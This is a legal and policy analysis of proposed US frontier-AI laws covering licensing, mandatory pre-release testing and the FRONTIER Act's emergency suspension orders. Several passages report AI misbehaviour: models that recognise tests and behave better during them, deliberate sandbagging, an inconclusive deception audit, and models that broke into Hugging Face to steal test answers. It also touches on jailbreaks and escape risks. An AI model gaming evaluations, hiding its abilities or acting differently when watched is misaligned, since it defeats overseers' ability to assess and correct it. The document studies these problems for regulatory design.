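Adam Schiff came to licensing through the idea of placing independent monitors inside AI companies. In *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands* (September 2026), he called such monitors one of the most promising suggestions and argued that only legislation could make every company accept them. He compared the situation to social media, where he thought Congress had failed by letting companies regulate themselves.

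On 3 December he announced the MONITOR Act as part of what he called a "major AI safety package", in a press release carried by Targeted News Service. According to Hashim and colleagues, the bill as introduced would license advanced models and require approval before release. A new regulator in the Commerce Department would oversee the system. Independent verification organisations would test the models, whereas under the SAFE AI Act draft the government would do so itself. Stronger state laws would stay in force. Hashim and colleagues don't give a coverage threshold, a deadline for decisions or the penalties, so the example below uses a deadline from S. 5616 to give a sense of scale.

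Suppose the act is in force, and a developer finishes a hosted, general-purpose model in early March and hopes to start selling access in April. The model is advanced enough to need approval, so the developer must first give an independent verification organisation what it needs to examine the model. The examiners would presumably check whether the model can help someone make a weapon or break into computer systems, and how easily users can get around its safeguards. Their findings go to the Commerce regulator at the end of March.

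Hashim and colleagues describe an approval that is required only for release. A developer without it cannot sell its model, but its own engineers may well be using the model already. Under the SAFE AI Act draft, government evaluators would examine a model before internal deployment too.

If the regulator had 90 days, as the Office would under S. 5616, its answer would be due around the end of June. By comparison, GPT-5.6 went from limited preview to public release in 13 days, after about a month of government access. If the deadline passed without an answer, the developer could release the model under S. 5616, but would still lack permission under a licensing system. The developer could sue under the Administrative Procedure Act, which lets a judge order an agency to act when it has delayed unreasonably, but the judge would normally order the regulator to make a decision, not to approve the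 release.

If the regulator approves a model, the developer can start selling access to it. Developers keep training models that customers already use, so the question of whether a changed model needs new approval arises within weeks. Requiring approval for every change would overwhelm the regulator with applications and delay security fixes, but with no such requirement a developer could get a cautious version approved and then train it into something else. The July FRONTIER text would require a new transparency report when a developer has "substantially modified" a model, and a licensing law could use the same threshold. The law would still need to define the term, perhaps by the amount of extra training or by a jump in test results, because developers have a strong incentive to call their changes minor.

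*If the regulator refuses*, say because the examiners found an easy way to make the model write working attack code, the developer can improve the safeguards and apply again. It can also go to court, but most developers would probably negotiate, because they would be in a weaker position than a company fighting a prohibition. If a judge suspends a prohibition, the company can release its model while the case continues, but suspending a refusal usually leaves the developer without a licence.

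People's views of this bargaining position probably depend on how much they trust the regulator. An official with good technical advice could use it to get dangerous flaws fixed quickly, but one with a grudge could use it to extract concessions unrelated to safety. Some critics would also object that requiring a licence to publish a model is a prior restraint on speech.

A mistaken approval is more serious if the developer wants to publish the weights, because the regulator could withdraw its approval of a hosted model but could not recall published weights. The graded licences in Romney's 2024 framework would sensibly have let officials approve a model for hosted use while refusing publication.

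### The case for making developers wait

That difference between hosted and open-weight models is one of the best arguments for licensing, because mistakes that cannot be undone have to be caught before release. Carmakers can recall faulty cars because they can find most of the owners and repair the fault, but a developer cannot recall published weights or the instructions for a pathogen that its hosted model has already given to someone. Liability helps less than usual in such cases, because the damage from a catastrophe could far exceed anything the company could pay.

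A licence requirement also shifts the burden of producing evidence from the agency to the developer. Before issuing an emergency order, an agency has to learn of a danger and then establish it, and most of the information it needs is inside the company, as OpenAI's June alert was. A developer that can't sell its product without approval has a commercial reason to bring its evidence to the agency.

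A developer that spends an extra two months on testing may lose customers to a rival that does not, even if both would prefer to be careful. Requiring the testing by law makes both wait. This may be partly why Sam Altman asked Congress for a licensing agency in 2023, although a large company can also bear the cost of licensing more easily than a small one.

The MONITOR Act would also in effect formalise the Trump administration's current approach, as Hashim and colleagues wrote. If officials are going to hold models back anyway, a statute could at least make them apply published criteria, give reasons and answer to a court. This argument is good but limited, because a licensing law would restrict far more than officials have restricted informally. The informal restrictions of June 2026 affected two companies and ended within weeks. A licensing law would apply to every covered model, including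 the many that no official would have worried about, and Congress rarely abolishes a regulator.

### Approving models without reliable tests

The main objection to the design is that the agency would have to judge whether models are safe before anyone knows how to measure safety.

Part of the problem is statistical. If testers make *n* independent attempts to get dangerous help from a model and none succeeds, they can be 95% confident only that the true success rate *p* is below about 3/*n*. This bound comes from setting (1 − *p*)^*n* equal to 0.05 and solving for *p*. After 10,000 failed attempts, the rate could still be as high as 0.03%. A model that handles 100 million requests a day could then give dangerous help 30,000 times a day if those requests resembled the test. Most users never ask for anything dangerous, but those who do will look for the weakest point and share what they find,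 so the true success rate for a determined attacker could be much higher than testers estimate.

Unlike drugs, frontier models can sometimes recognise a test and may behave better during it. Tests can also be dangerous, as the Hugging Face break-in showed, so a law that requires more tests of that kind must ensure that testers can contain them.

An agency in this position might approve every model that passed a limited set of tests, and customers would take the approval as a guarantee. The Federal Aviation Administration certified the Boeing 737 MAX after delegating much of the checking to Boeing's own employees, and 346 people died in two crashes. The agency might instead refuse models on suspicion and then lose in court because it could not explain why one model was more dangerous than another.

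None of these proposals makes a developer prove that its model is safe. Blumenthal and Hawley's framework ties the licence mostly to the company's practices. An inspector can check, for example, whether a company has a working system for reporting incidents, even if nobody can measure the model's risk precisely. Under S. 5616, the Office would first estimate a "baseline risk", meaning how well a person could create one of the listed threats without a covered frontier model. The evaluation would then assess how much the model adds. Researchers can study this with a fairly ordinary experiment, by giving the same task to people with and without the model and comparing how far they get.

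The baseline excludes only covered models, so a person working without one may still have help from any model trained with fewer than 10^26 operations. As those smaller models improve, the baseline rises and a new frontier model adds less to it. This is partly reasonable, since refusing to license a model does little good if criminals can get the same help elsewhere. But the standard could loosen over time even as the absolute danger grew.

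S. 5616 would also give the Office a year to design its evaluation, and would bring in staff from agencies that already know about nuclear weapons, disease and hacking. This helps much less with loss of control than with weapons. The government has studied for decades what it takes to build a weapon, which provides a baseline for the evaluation. No comparable baseline exists for a model escaping its developer, because that can't happen without the model. The bill's test is workable partly because its list of dangers omits loss of control.

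The Center for AI Policy's model bill puts the burden of proof on the applicant, so a high-concern model must wait until its developer makes a convincing case for it. Opponents can reply that nobody can prove a model will never do something terrible, so an agency that took this burden seriously would refuse every powerful model, including those that would have cured diseases or found security flaws before criminals did. The bill's tiers spare weaker models, but the problem remains for high-concern ones. Congress would have to decide how much doubt to accept for those models, and none of the proposals specifies a threshold.

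## Mandatory government tests before release

A testing law requires a developer to let examiners test a model before its public release. The law can require the developer either to take part in the tests or to pass them. If the developer only has to take part, it may release a model even after examiners find that it gives a beginner working instructions for a nerve agent. A law that requires passing would keep that model off the market until the developer fixed the problem.

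OpenAI and Anthropic each proposed mandatory testing in June 2026. OpenAI's plan called for an evaluation by the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department's AI testing unit. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) points out that CAISI could not block a release under this plan, and that a developer could go ahead if CAISI missed its deadline. Anthropic proposed independent tests and government authority to block or delay deployments that pose catastrophic risks, Quartz (2026) reported.

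A testing requirement can still do some good. OpenAI's *A blueprint for a federal framework* argues that the government has classified intelligence, weapons expertise and secure computing that no private company can replicate. Government testers may therefore notice a danger that the developer missed. Most developers would then fix it, if only because releasing a model after a written warning would count against them in a later lawsuit. But the law would not stop a developer that thought the warning was exaggerated or expected a rival to release first.

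### What S. 2938 would require

Hawley and Blumenthal introduced S. 2938, the *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025*, on 29 September 2025. As introduced, the bill would give the Energy Department 90 days from enactment to set up an Advanced Artificial Intelligence Evaluation Program.

The bill covers any AI system trained with more than 10^26 operations, whether or not it is general-purpose. The Energy Secretary could propose a different definition, but it would take effect only if Congress enacted a joint resolution approving it, which is about as hard as passing a new law. Anthropic's proposal starts at 10^25 operations, a tenth of that, but covers only companies with more than $500 million in AI revenue or more than $1 billion in AI research spending.

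A developer of a covered system would have to participate in the programme. It would also have to hand over, on request, whatever the department needs to run the programme, which may include:

- the system's underlying code;
- the data used to train it;
- the model weights;
- the interface engine or other software that puts the model to use;
- detailed information about its architecture and training.

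The weights are the most useful item on this list and the most dangerous to hand over. With a copy, testers can retrain the model to remove its safeguards and see what it can do without them. But the copy also gives spies a second place to steal the weights from, and S. 2938 has no rules on how the department must guard it.

Section 4 forbids anyone to deploy a covered system in interstate or foreign commerce without complying with both duties. As in S. 5616, deploying means giving outsiders access, so the ban does not cover training or internal use. The duties begin before deployment, because the bill counts anyone taking steps to start a training run as a developer. A company that refused to hand over information at that stage could keep training, but it would owe at least $1 million in fines for each day it refused.

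S. 2938 would fine developers who violate it at least $1 million a day, with no upper limit. S. 5616, the 2024 bill, would have capped the fine for most violations at $1 million a day. But S. 2938 has no prison term, so a company with enough at stake might pay the fine rather than comply.

The ban also depends on whether the *person* deploying a system is in compliance, without specifying which model the violation must concern. Under a literal reading, a developer that withheld data about one unreleased model could not lawfully offer any of its covered models. A court might well reject that reading, but few companies would want to risk penalties of a million dollars a day by assuming it would.

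### Taking part or passing

According to Nextgov's *Senators propose federal approval framework for advanced AI systems going to market* (2025), a system would have to meet the bill's "required safety criteria" before it could enter commerce. The bill, S. 2938, contains no such criteria. The programme must "offer" testing, give the developer a formal report on the risks, and develop "recommended" containment protocols. The bill does not set a passing score, let the Energy Secretary reject a model, or oblige the developer to follow the recommendations. It requires systems to be tested but does not require approval before release.

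S. 2938 does not define "participate", so it is unclear whether a developer must wait for the test results before releasing a model. The department could argue that a company that releases its model halfway through the tests has not participated in them. The company could answer that the bill sets no timetable for testing and gives the secretary no general power to write rules that would set one. The company probably has the better argument, since Congress could easily have banned deployment until the tests were complete.

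Under S. 2938, an official who wanted to stop a model would do better to keep asking for documents. The bill requires developers to supply what is "necessary to carry out the program", and it doesn't limit how many requests officials can make or how long those requests can take. A developer could sue over an unnecessary request but would lose time doing so. The bill could therefore hold back a harmless model because its developer was slow to send training data, and still let a dangerous model go on sale if its developer sent everything promptly.

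Adding a pass mark would take more than an extra sentence, because the bill defines what the programme tests for so broadly. The tests would estimate how likely a system is to cause an "adverse AI incident". That term covers threats to critical infrastructure, weaponisation by an adversary, "scheming" (a system deceiving its designers or operators) and loss of control, which S. 5616 left out. The bill's definition of loss of control includes any system that behaves contrary to its instructions, as every chatbot sometimes does. An adverse incident can also be a significant erosion of civil liberties, economic competition and healthy labour markets. These effects depend on how millions of people use a model, and no laboratory test could measure them in advance. If a developer had to show a low likelihood of everything on the list, the department could find grounds to refuse any model.

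The bill's stated purpose is to give Congress data on which to base regulation. Within 360 days of enactment, the secretary would have to send Congress a detailed recommendation for permanent oversight, including standards, certification procedures and licensing requirements. If the department took its full 90 days to set up the programme, the first recommendation would draw on about nine months of testing. The secretary would update the recommendation every year, and the programme would end after seven years unless Congress renewed it.

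The programme must also develop options for managing artificial superintelligence, which the bill defines roughly as AI that can match or exceed people at most mental tasks, work alone for long periods, and change itself in ways that might escape human control. Those options may include nationalisation. In *The Hawley-Blumenthal AI Risk Evaluation Act*, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that campaigns against building superintelligence, welcomed this as a sign that the drafters take the subject seriously. But the recommendations would not be binding, and Congress would have to pass a second law before an official could halt a model for failing a test.

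Blumenthal also promised that the bill would inform the public, according to Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*. The bill's text does little to achieve this. It provides for classified testing, sends the test reports to developers and the recommendations to Congress, and does not require anyone to publish the results. A hospital choosing between two models might never learn that one had done badly in the tests.

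In September 2026 Hawley and Blumenthal pressed congressional leaders for a vote. "Industry-led evaluations are not enough," they wrote in a letter quoted in *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* (Solender, 2026). They cited incidents that summer in which AI agents hacked into outside systems, but their bill is poorly suited to the best-known one, the Hugging Face break-in. Its ban on deployment would not have covered the unreleased prototype behind most of the break-in, and OpenAI could have argued that it owed the department no information about the prototype, because the bill defines developers by their work on systems "for use in interstate or foreign commerce".

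### The American AI Security Act

Representatives Josh Gottheimer, a New Jersey Democrat, and Mike Lawler, a New York Republican, introduced a national security testing bill on 18 September 2026. It would require developers of the most powerful models to give the NSA full access before release, according to *US AI Security Laws Take Center Stage in 2026* (Mills, 2026). The agency would examine whether a model could help someone carry out cyberattacks or develop chemical, biological or radiological weapons. These dangers are easier to test for than most of those in S. 2938, but they don't include models escaping their developers' control.

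The bill would require roughly the testing that Executive Order 14409 makes voluntary, and would add weapons tests to the order's cyber tests. According to Mills, the introduced version has the NSA review models before release but does not let it control training or block a model, whatever it finds. By that account, the bill is another testing requirement, and the government could act against a company that refused access but not against one whose model did badly.

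Gottheimer may want the reviews partly as an early warning. In June, three months before he introduced the bill, he said that developers must share models that have dangerous capabilities with the government and operators of critical infrastructure (Office of Congressman Josh Gottheimer, *Gottheimer Statement on White House AI Executive Order*, 2026). If a model can find flaws in hospital software, hospitals benefit from learning about those flaws before its release, even if that release isn't delayed. Early warning helps much less against biological weapons, because companies can often fix software flaws in days or weeks, while a new vaccine usually takes far longer to develop.

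### The SAFE AI Act draft

Jacobs, Maloy and Beyer published an outline of the Safe and Accountable Federal Evaluations of Artificial Intelligence (SAFE AI) Act on 19 November 2026 and a discussion draft about two weeks later. Maloy wanted developers to show "they've done their homework" before their systems were widely used, according to *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, 2026).

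As Hashim and colleagues describe the discussion draft, government evaluators would work inside AI companies and test models before internal or external deployment. Models would have to meet safety standards set by the government, and the Commerce Secretary could block the release of one that seemed unacceptably dangerous. They say the MONITOR Act, unlike this draft, would require approval before every release. The draft would still amount to a licensing requirement if the evaluators had to confirm in advance that each model met the standards.

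A developer could read the standards in advance and plan for them. The secretary's judgement would be harder to predict, but the secretary could catch a danger that nobody foresaw when writing the standards. For example, a new model might pass every required test but be found, shortly before release, to have a dangerous capability that the tests don't cover.

Other regulators already place staff on site, as the Nuclear Regulatory Commission does with resident inspectors at every operating nuclear power plant. An evaluator stationed at OpenAI might have heard about the June alert. Inspectors who spend years with a company can start to share its views, so the commission limits how long they stay at one plant. The Institute for Security and Technology thought government testing could be faster and more independent than a new private testing industry, at least while there are only about five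 frontier labs.

A rule requiring tests before internal deployment would have to define deployment. Researchers try out saved copies of a model throughout training, often within hours of making them. If each trial counts as deployment, the evaluators will hold up ordinary research every day. If only company-wide use counts, a small team can use a dangerous prototype extensively before anyone has to test it. The Hugging Face break-in happened during an evaluation, so such a rule would have helped only if government staff had overseen that evaluation or tested the prototype earlier.

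The SAFE AI Act draft would give the government far more authority over training than the other two texts would. According to Hashim and colleagues, it would let CAISI require companies to set and keep to limits on how fast their models' capabilities grow, or on what goes into developing them. Computing power is one of the main inputs, so CAISI could in effect cap the size of a training run. It could also require a certain level of human oversight, which would let it ban fully automated AI research. CAISI could impose these requirements without a model first failing a test.

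Most of these provisions would take effect 18 months after enactment. If Congress passed the draft in July 2027, the tests would begin in January 2029, perhaps several generations of models later. The Commerce Secretary would get emergency powers almost immediately, and so could stop a dangerous model for about a year and a half before the testing programme meant to identify such models had started.

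### Tests as grounds for a halt

Some tests measure what a model can do, and others measure what it tends to do when nobody has told it to misbehave. Testers are much better at measuring ability. The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* found that in 2025 models began to complete expert-level cyber tasks, which typically require at least ten years of experience. In 2023 they had managed only tasks suited to someone with less than a year. When a model completes such a task, a regulator has solid evidence of the ability and can show a judge the record.

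A model's failure on an ability test is weaker evidence than a success, because the model might have succeeded with better instructions, better tools or more time. Such a test can therefore justify a halt more easily than a release. Successes also need checking. The models that broke into Hugging Face were trying to steal the answers to their test, and a high score obtained that way would have overstated the skill OpenAI meant to measure, though it would have been strong evidence of a different skill.

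A model might also do badly on a test on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025), a study led by the UK institute, tested whether this could be detected in five models. One team trained some of the models to hide their abilities, and a second team could not reliably tell which ones. Training a model on a single correct demonstration restored the hidden performance, but it sometimes improved the honest models too, so an improvement did not prove that a model had been sandbagging.

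That result is a good argument for the long list of materials in S. 2938. Examiners with only the customer chat window could not have used the method that worked best, because it required retraining the models.

Tests of what a model tends to do have a deeper problem, because the model may behave well only when it recognises a test. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, chaired by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, warned that models had become more likely to distinguish tests from real use, and that dangerous capabilities could go undetected as a result. According to Anthropic's February 2026 safety report on Claude Opus 4.6, the outside testing group Apollo Research examined early versions for signs of deception but declined to give a formal assessment because the model so often mentioned that it might be in a test. Apollo thought it would learn little without substantial further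 experiments.

A simple calculation shows why running more tests of the same kind would not help. Suppose a model misbehaves at a rate *p* when it thinks a situation is real and never when it recognises a test, and that it recognises a fraction *r* of the tests. The testers will then measure a rate of

(1 − *r*) × *p*

If the model recognises 90% of the tests and behaves well in those, and testers see misbehaviour in 0.1% of all tests, then its true rate of misbehaviour, *p*, is 1%, ten times the measured rate. Running more tests would only make the 0.1% figure more precise. Testers can try to estimate *r*, the share of tests the model recognises, from its written reasoning, but a model can recognise a test without writing that down. If it recognises every test, testers learn nothing about *p* from the results.

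Researchers can partly get around a model's ability to recognise tests by looking inside the model. In 2025 Anthropic suppressed the internal signals that Claude Sonnet 4.5 seemed to use to recognise artificial situations, and the model then misbehaved more often in some tests. This method requires access to the model's weights. It gives a rough idea of how much the model's good behaviour depends on recognising a test, though researchers can't be sure they have found all the relevant signals.

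Under S. 2938, an inconclusive test like Apollo's would not matter, because the developer only has to take part. A law that required models to pass would have to specify how to treat an inconclusive result. If it counts as a failure, developers of the most perceptive models may be unable to release them, however safe they are. If it counts as a pass, a model could pass by making itself hard to assess.

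A regulator could justify a halt more easily over weak safeguards than over loss of control, because evidence of weak safeguards is much harder to dispute. When testers find a jailbreak that makes a model write working attack code, the jailbreak will usually work for customers too, since it depends on what the user types and much less on whether the model thinks it is being tested. The developer can check the finding, and the regulator can test the fix. If a model tries to escape during a test, however, its developer can argue that the model was playing along with an obviously artificial story, and the regulator may have no good way to prove otherwise before release.

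Some of the missing evidence could come from a limited release, such as OpenAI's preview of GPT-5.6. Customers give the model real work, so it isn't responding to a test it could recognise, and the developer can still withdraw it if something goes wrong. But a law that forbids all outside access until a model passes the government's tests would rule out a limited release, unless Congress made an exception.

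## Emergency orders to suspend a model

An emergency power lets an official act when a danger appears months after a model's release, once customers have found new uses for it or its developer has trained it further. A test before release cannot catch such a danger. The most detailed emergency power drafted so far is in section 8 of the FRONTIER Act, which Obernolte and Trahan introduced on 23 July 2026.

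The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a bill from July, would let a developer release a model without prior approval if it publishes a transparency report. But under section 8, the Commerce Secretary could suspend or restrict the model's training, internal use or deployment on finding that it presents an "imminent catastrophic risk". The power would therefore cover models that nobody outside the company had used.

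### What counts as an imminent catastrophic risk

The July bill defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a developer's work with a frontier model will materially contribute to harm of a certain size. The harm must be death or serious injury to more than 50 people, or more than $1 billion in damage to property or loss of it. It must also arise from a single incident in which the model does one of the following:

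- provides help that is not publicly available in developing or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or cyber weapon;
- carries out a cyberattack, or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it, with no meaningful human oversight;
- evades the control of its developer or user.

The Office of Rep. Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) gives the casualty threshold as "50+", but under the bill 50 casualties would not be enough. Property includes intangible property but not the value of shares, so an attack that cut a bank's market value by $2 billion but destroyed very little would not count.

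The words "single incident" exclude harm that builds up slowly. If a model broke into 10,000 unrelated companies over a year and did $200,000 of damage at each, the total would be $2 billion, but the developer could argue that no single incident came near the threshold. The June discussion draft that preceded the bill did not include those words, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*.

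The FRONTIER Act also excludes information that people can already get in much the same form, unless they get it from another foundation model (a broadly trained, general-purpose AI model). A developer could not defend its model by pointing out that a rival's chatbot gives the same instructions. This exception avoids a weakness of S. 5616, the 2024 bill, under which a new model would look less dangerous as smaller AI models improved.

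An *imminent* catastrophic risk is "a present or impending catastrophic risk". People usually call a danger imminent when the harm is about to happen. Under this definition, only the risk has to be present or impending, and a risk can be present for years before any harm occurs. A hosted model that could guide a beginner through making a pathogen poses a present risk even if no beginner has asked it to. On this reading, almost every catastrophic risk from a model already in use is imminent.

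A judge might not accept such a literal reading. In *Bond v. United States* (2014), prosecutors had charged a woman under a chemical weapons law for putting irritant chemicals on a rival's door handle, which the law's broad definition seemed to cover. The Supreme Court ruled against them, partly because nobody would ordinarily call those irritants a chemical weapon. By the same reasoning, the Secretary would probably have to show some urgency. But the bill doesn't specify how much, and a developer and the Secretary could reasonably disagree about whether a harm expected in six months is imminent.

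### How the Secretary would learn of a danger

Section 8 applies to any developer that has trained, or started to train, a model using more than 10^26 operations. The count includes both the initial training run and later training. Developers above this threshold are covered regardless of revenue, including a small company with one very large model.

The July bill would create an Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security, who could raise the computing threshold by regulation but not lower it. If developers learned to build equally dangerous models with computing power below the threshold, the bill would not cover those models unless Congress amended it.

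Bigger companies have more duties, and these are what would give the Secretary most of the information needed for an order:

| Developer | Size over the previous 36 months | Main additional duties |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | No minimum | Report critical safety incidents; publish transparency reports |
| Large frontier developer | Revenue above $50 million and at least $1 billion in AI development spending | Publish a safety framework; hire an auditor; summarise the risks of internal use, normally every three months |
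| Very large frontier developer | Revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion in AI development spending | Hire a licensed independent verification organisation |

The verifier would have access to the company's unredacted records, staff and systems, and would report to the Under Secretary at least every six months. If new information undermined an earlier favourable report, the verifier would have seven days to file another. If it determined that a model's inadequate safeguards posed an imminent catastrophic risk, it would have to refer the matter to the Secretary as soon as practicable, and within 72 hours.

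The June draft required verifiers to refer imminent risks to the federal and state attorneys general, according to DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026). An attorney general would have had to go to court. The July bill improves on this by sending the warning to the official who can stop the model, though it sets no deadline for that official to respond.

The 72 hours start when the verifier makes its determination, not when it first finds evidence. A verifier could investigate for three weeks, reach a determination on a Friday, and meet the deadline by calling the Secretary on Monday. It would also have to judge whether the safeguards were "acceptable", which under the bill means good enough for the model's expected benefits to outweigh its catastrophic risk. The Secretary's own finding doesn't require weighing benefits against risk, so a verifier that expected a model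 to cure several diseases might not have to refer a risk on which the Secretary could act.

Verifiers would have some reason to speak up about problems. A verifier that approved a model with inadequate safeguards would lose its licence, unless it had identified the problem and recommended a fix that the developer failed to make. It would also be immune from most lawsuits over a catastrophe. But the developer hires the verifier and presumably pays it. The bill tries to address this by requiring the Under Secretary to write rules on conflicts of interest and independence from the AI industry.

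Section 8 has no delayed effective date, so the Secretary could use the emergency power as soon as the bill became law, before any of these verifiers were working. The Under Secretary would have 180 days to write the licensing rules, and the largest developers would not need a verifier until a year after the first verifier able to take a client got its licence. For well over a year, the Secretary would depend mostly on developers' own reports.

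The FRONTIER Act would require developers to report a loss of control or a theft of weights within 72 hours of learning enough to reasonably believe it had happened. Unlike the Kill Switch Act, it has no general exception for events during structured testing, so a break-in like the one at Hugging Face could be reportable. OpenAI might still have reported that break-in late, arguing that the June alert did not yet give it a reasonable belief that it had lost control.

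An employee who disagreed with such a decision could report the incident confidentially, because the bill opens the incident channel to the public. But *Congress moves at tech pace* points out that the July bill does not protect the employee's job afterwards. The June draft protected employees and independent contractors.

### From a provisional order to a final one

The Secretary would have to begin with a provisional order, which would require only a "preliminary determination" that an imminent catastrophic risk exists. Normally the developer would first get notice, a chance to fix the problem and a chance to be heard. The Secretary could skip these steps if the danger left no time for them, but would have to explain why in writing when serving the order. Promptly after the order took effect, the developer would then get its chance to fix the problem.

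If enacted, the July bill would let the Secretary serve a provisional order on a developer without notice. The order would take effect the same day and last at most 45 days, so an order served on 1 March 2027 would lapse by 15 April.

The developer has 10 days, until 11 March, to apply for an expedited hearing. The Secretary must hold the hearing and decide within 30 days of receiving the application. The provisional order lapses seven days after the decision, if that comes before the 45 days are up.

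| | Early application | Late application |
|---|---|---|
| Secretary serves the provisional order | 1 March | 1 March |
| Developer applies for a hearing | 2 March | 11 March |
| Secretary's deadline to decide | 1 April | 10 April |
| Seven days after that deadline | 8 April | 17 April |
| Provisional order lapses at the latest | 8 April | 15 April |

The developer that applies early gains a week. The one that waits gains nothing from the seven-day rule, because the 45-day limit ends the order two days sooner. In general, if the developer applies *a* days after service and the Secretary takes *d* days to decide, the provisional order lasts at most

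min(45, *a* + *d* + 7) days

If the Secretary takes all 30 days to decide, an application shortens the order only if it is made within the first week. A quicker decision shortens the order further. If the Secretary decided the 2 March application in only 10 days, the provisional order would lapse by 19 March.

To keep the model suspended after that, the Secretary must issue a final order while the provisional order is still in force. The final order requires a full written finding, with the facts and main reasons behind it, and the Secretary must first decide any application for a hearing. If the developer never applies for one, the Secretary could issue the final order as early as 12 March.

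Under these conditions, the government must act in time to keep a model suspended, whereas under a licensing law the developer must wait for approval. If the Secretary never decides the developer's application, no final order can follow, and the developer can switch the model back on when the 45 days end. The Secretary also cannot serve a second provisional order against the same activity unless the facts have materially changed.

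A final order lasts 90 days. One issued on 14 April, the last full day available after the late application, would lapse on 13 July. The Secretary could renew it for up to 90 days at a time, making a new finding each time based on the facts at the time of renewal. The bill sets no limit on the number of renewals, so a model could in principle stay suspended for years.

The developer could ask the Secretary at any time to lift an order, and the Secretary would have to answer within 14 days. Each order would have to state the conditions for lifting it, and the Secretary would have to lift it once the developer met them or the danger had passed. The Secretary would have to send Congress a copy of every order within three days. The Secretary would also have to publish final orders, with redactions where necessary, but not provisional ones.

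### The hearing

The developer would make its case to the Secretary who issued the order, or to a hearing officer chosen by the Secretary. The Secretary would have to share all the information behind the order and show that "adequate evidence" supports it. The bill does not define that phrase. Federal contracting rules, which use it as the standard for suspending companies suspected of misconduct, define it as enough information to support a reasonable belief, which is well short of proof.

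The Secretary can issue a provisional order without a technical assessment of the model. A final order requires an assessment only if the Secretary has published methods for judging such risks, and the bill doesn't require the Secretary to publish any. A Secretary who published none could therefore issue final orders without an assessment too. Congress could fix this by setting a deadline for publishing the methods.

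### What an order would cover

Instead of shutting down the whole model, the Secretary could restrict particular users, purposes or means of access, or permit use only while certain safeguards were in place. For example, if a model proved good at breaking into computer systems, the Secretary might let customers keep asking it questions but forbid the developer to run it as an agent with internet access. Such an order would be narrower than the export controls of June 2026, which ended up cutting off everyone.

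If the developer could remove the danger, the order would have to describe how. But the Secretary could also suspend a model that nobody yet knew how to fix, which is sensible because a halt is most useful in those cases.

Unless the Secretary decides otherwise, an order covers any model made by modifying the named model's weights, so that a developer cannot alter the model slightly and continue under another name. The modification could be further training, merging with another model, or compression, which means storing the weights less precisely or deleting some of them. The order also covers models developed after the order is served that learn in substantial part from the named model's outputs, weights or internal representations. The developer therefore could not use a suspended model to train a new one, a common technique called distillation.

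Copies saved earlier in training are harder to catch because they are not modified versions of the suspended model. A developer could restart from one unless the order named it too. The order would also have to name any model that had learned from the suspended one before the order arrived. The bill lets the Secretary name or add such models, but the department would have to know they existed.

The order binds the developer, its affiliates and its successors, and anyone who knows about the order and acts in concert with them. A cloud company that knowingly kept hosting a suspended model for the developer would probably be bound, but someone with no ties to the developer who had already downloaded an open-weight model would not be.

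Each violation of an order could cost up to $10 million a day, ten times the maximum for breaking the bill's reporting rules. A company that ignored a provisional order for its full 45 days could owe $450 million for one continuing violation. Anyone who wilfully broke an order could go to prison for up to 10 years and be fined up to $1 million per violation. The same penalties would apply to anyone who wilfully directed someone else to break one, such as an executive who told engineers to keep a suspended model running.

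### When a court could step in

While an order was still provisional, no court could review or pause it unless the developer argued that section 8, or the Secretary's authority under the act, was unconstitutional. If the order lapsed without a final one, the developer could have lost 45 days of business and never had an ordinary chance to show a judge that the Secretary was wrong. The sponsors' summary mentions exclusive judicial review in the federal district court in Washington but omits this restriction. Whether the Constitution lets Congress delay review this way is a separate dispute.

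A developer that wants to get to court quickly might skip the hearing so the Secretary could issue a final order sooner. But the Secretary would not have to issue it early and could leave the provisional order in effect until mid-April.

After a final order, the developer could sue in the Washington court, which would have 10 days to set a schedule. The order would stay in force meanwhile. The judge could overturn it on the usual grounds for agency decisions, such as that it was arbitrary or contrary to law. Judges can normally pause a government decision if the challenger will probably win and would suffer irreparable harm while waiting. Under section 8, the judge would have to find the order unlawful on those same grounds before pausing it, which takes longer and is harder to show.

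A developer that disobeyed a final order could not contest its validity in a later case over penalties. A developer that believed the Secretary had made a mistake would therefore have to obey the order while challenging it in court.

### The only lawful route

The July bill would make section 8 the only way for any federal department or official, "including the President", to limit a developer's work with a frontier model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. Officials could not rely on any other law for this purpose unless that law expressly referred to section 8. If they tried, the action would be unenforceable and the developer could sue immediately.

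Congress can probably bind the president this way in most cases. Justice Robert Jackson wrote in the steel seizure case that a president's power is at its lowest when he acts against the will of Congress, and this clause would make that will clear. A president might still claim independent constitutional authority in wartime. More practically, the president could tell the Commerce Secretary to issue an order and dismiss a Secretary who refused, but the order would still have to meet section 8's deadlines and evidence requirements.

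The clause would benefit developers considerably, because an official who wanted to stop a dangerous model would have to use the statute, which provides for hearings and deadlines, instead of an export-control letter, which provides for neither. But it applies only to actions based in substantial part on an imminent catastrophic risk. A future Secretary could cite the same grounds as Lutnick's letter to Anthropic, deny that any catastrophe was imminent, and argue that section 8 did not apply.

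Oddly, an official who alleged the gravest danger would have to give reasons, hold a hearing and observe time limits, while one who alleged something vaguer could still use older powers with fewer restrictions. A developer could sue and argue that catastrophic risk was the real reason for the order, but it would have to prove this from the government's own documents. The clause would work better if it covered every federal attempt to halt a frontier model on safety grounds, whatever degree of danger the official alleged.

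Requiring the Commerce Secretary's signature could also delay the response to a real emergency. If a model were attacking hospital computers on a Saturday night, other agencies might have the relevant staff on duty but would need the Secretary to sign the order. This might take only an hour or two, since an order takes effect on service and needs no hearing beforehand. But the department would have to prepare to act that quickly, and section 8 does not require it to keep an office open at night.

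### Trahan's revised bill

The July bill never reached a House vote. LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) lists three Republican and three Democratic sponsors and shows the bill pending before the Energy and Commerce Committee. Kelley reported that Subramanyam, one of the Democratic sponsors, had pushed for the committee to amend the bill and vote on it in September.

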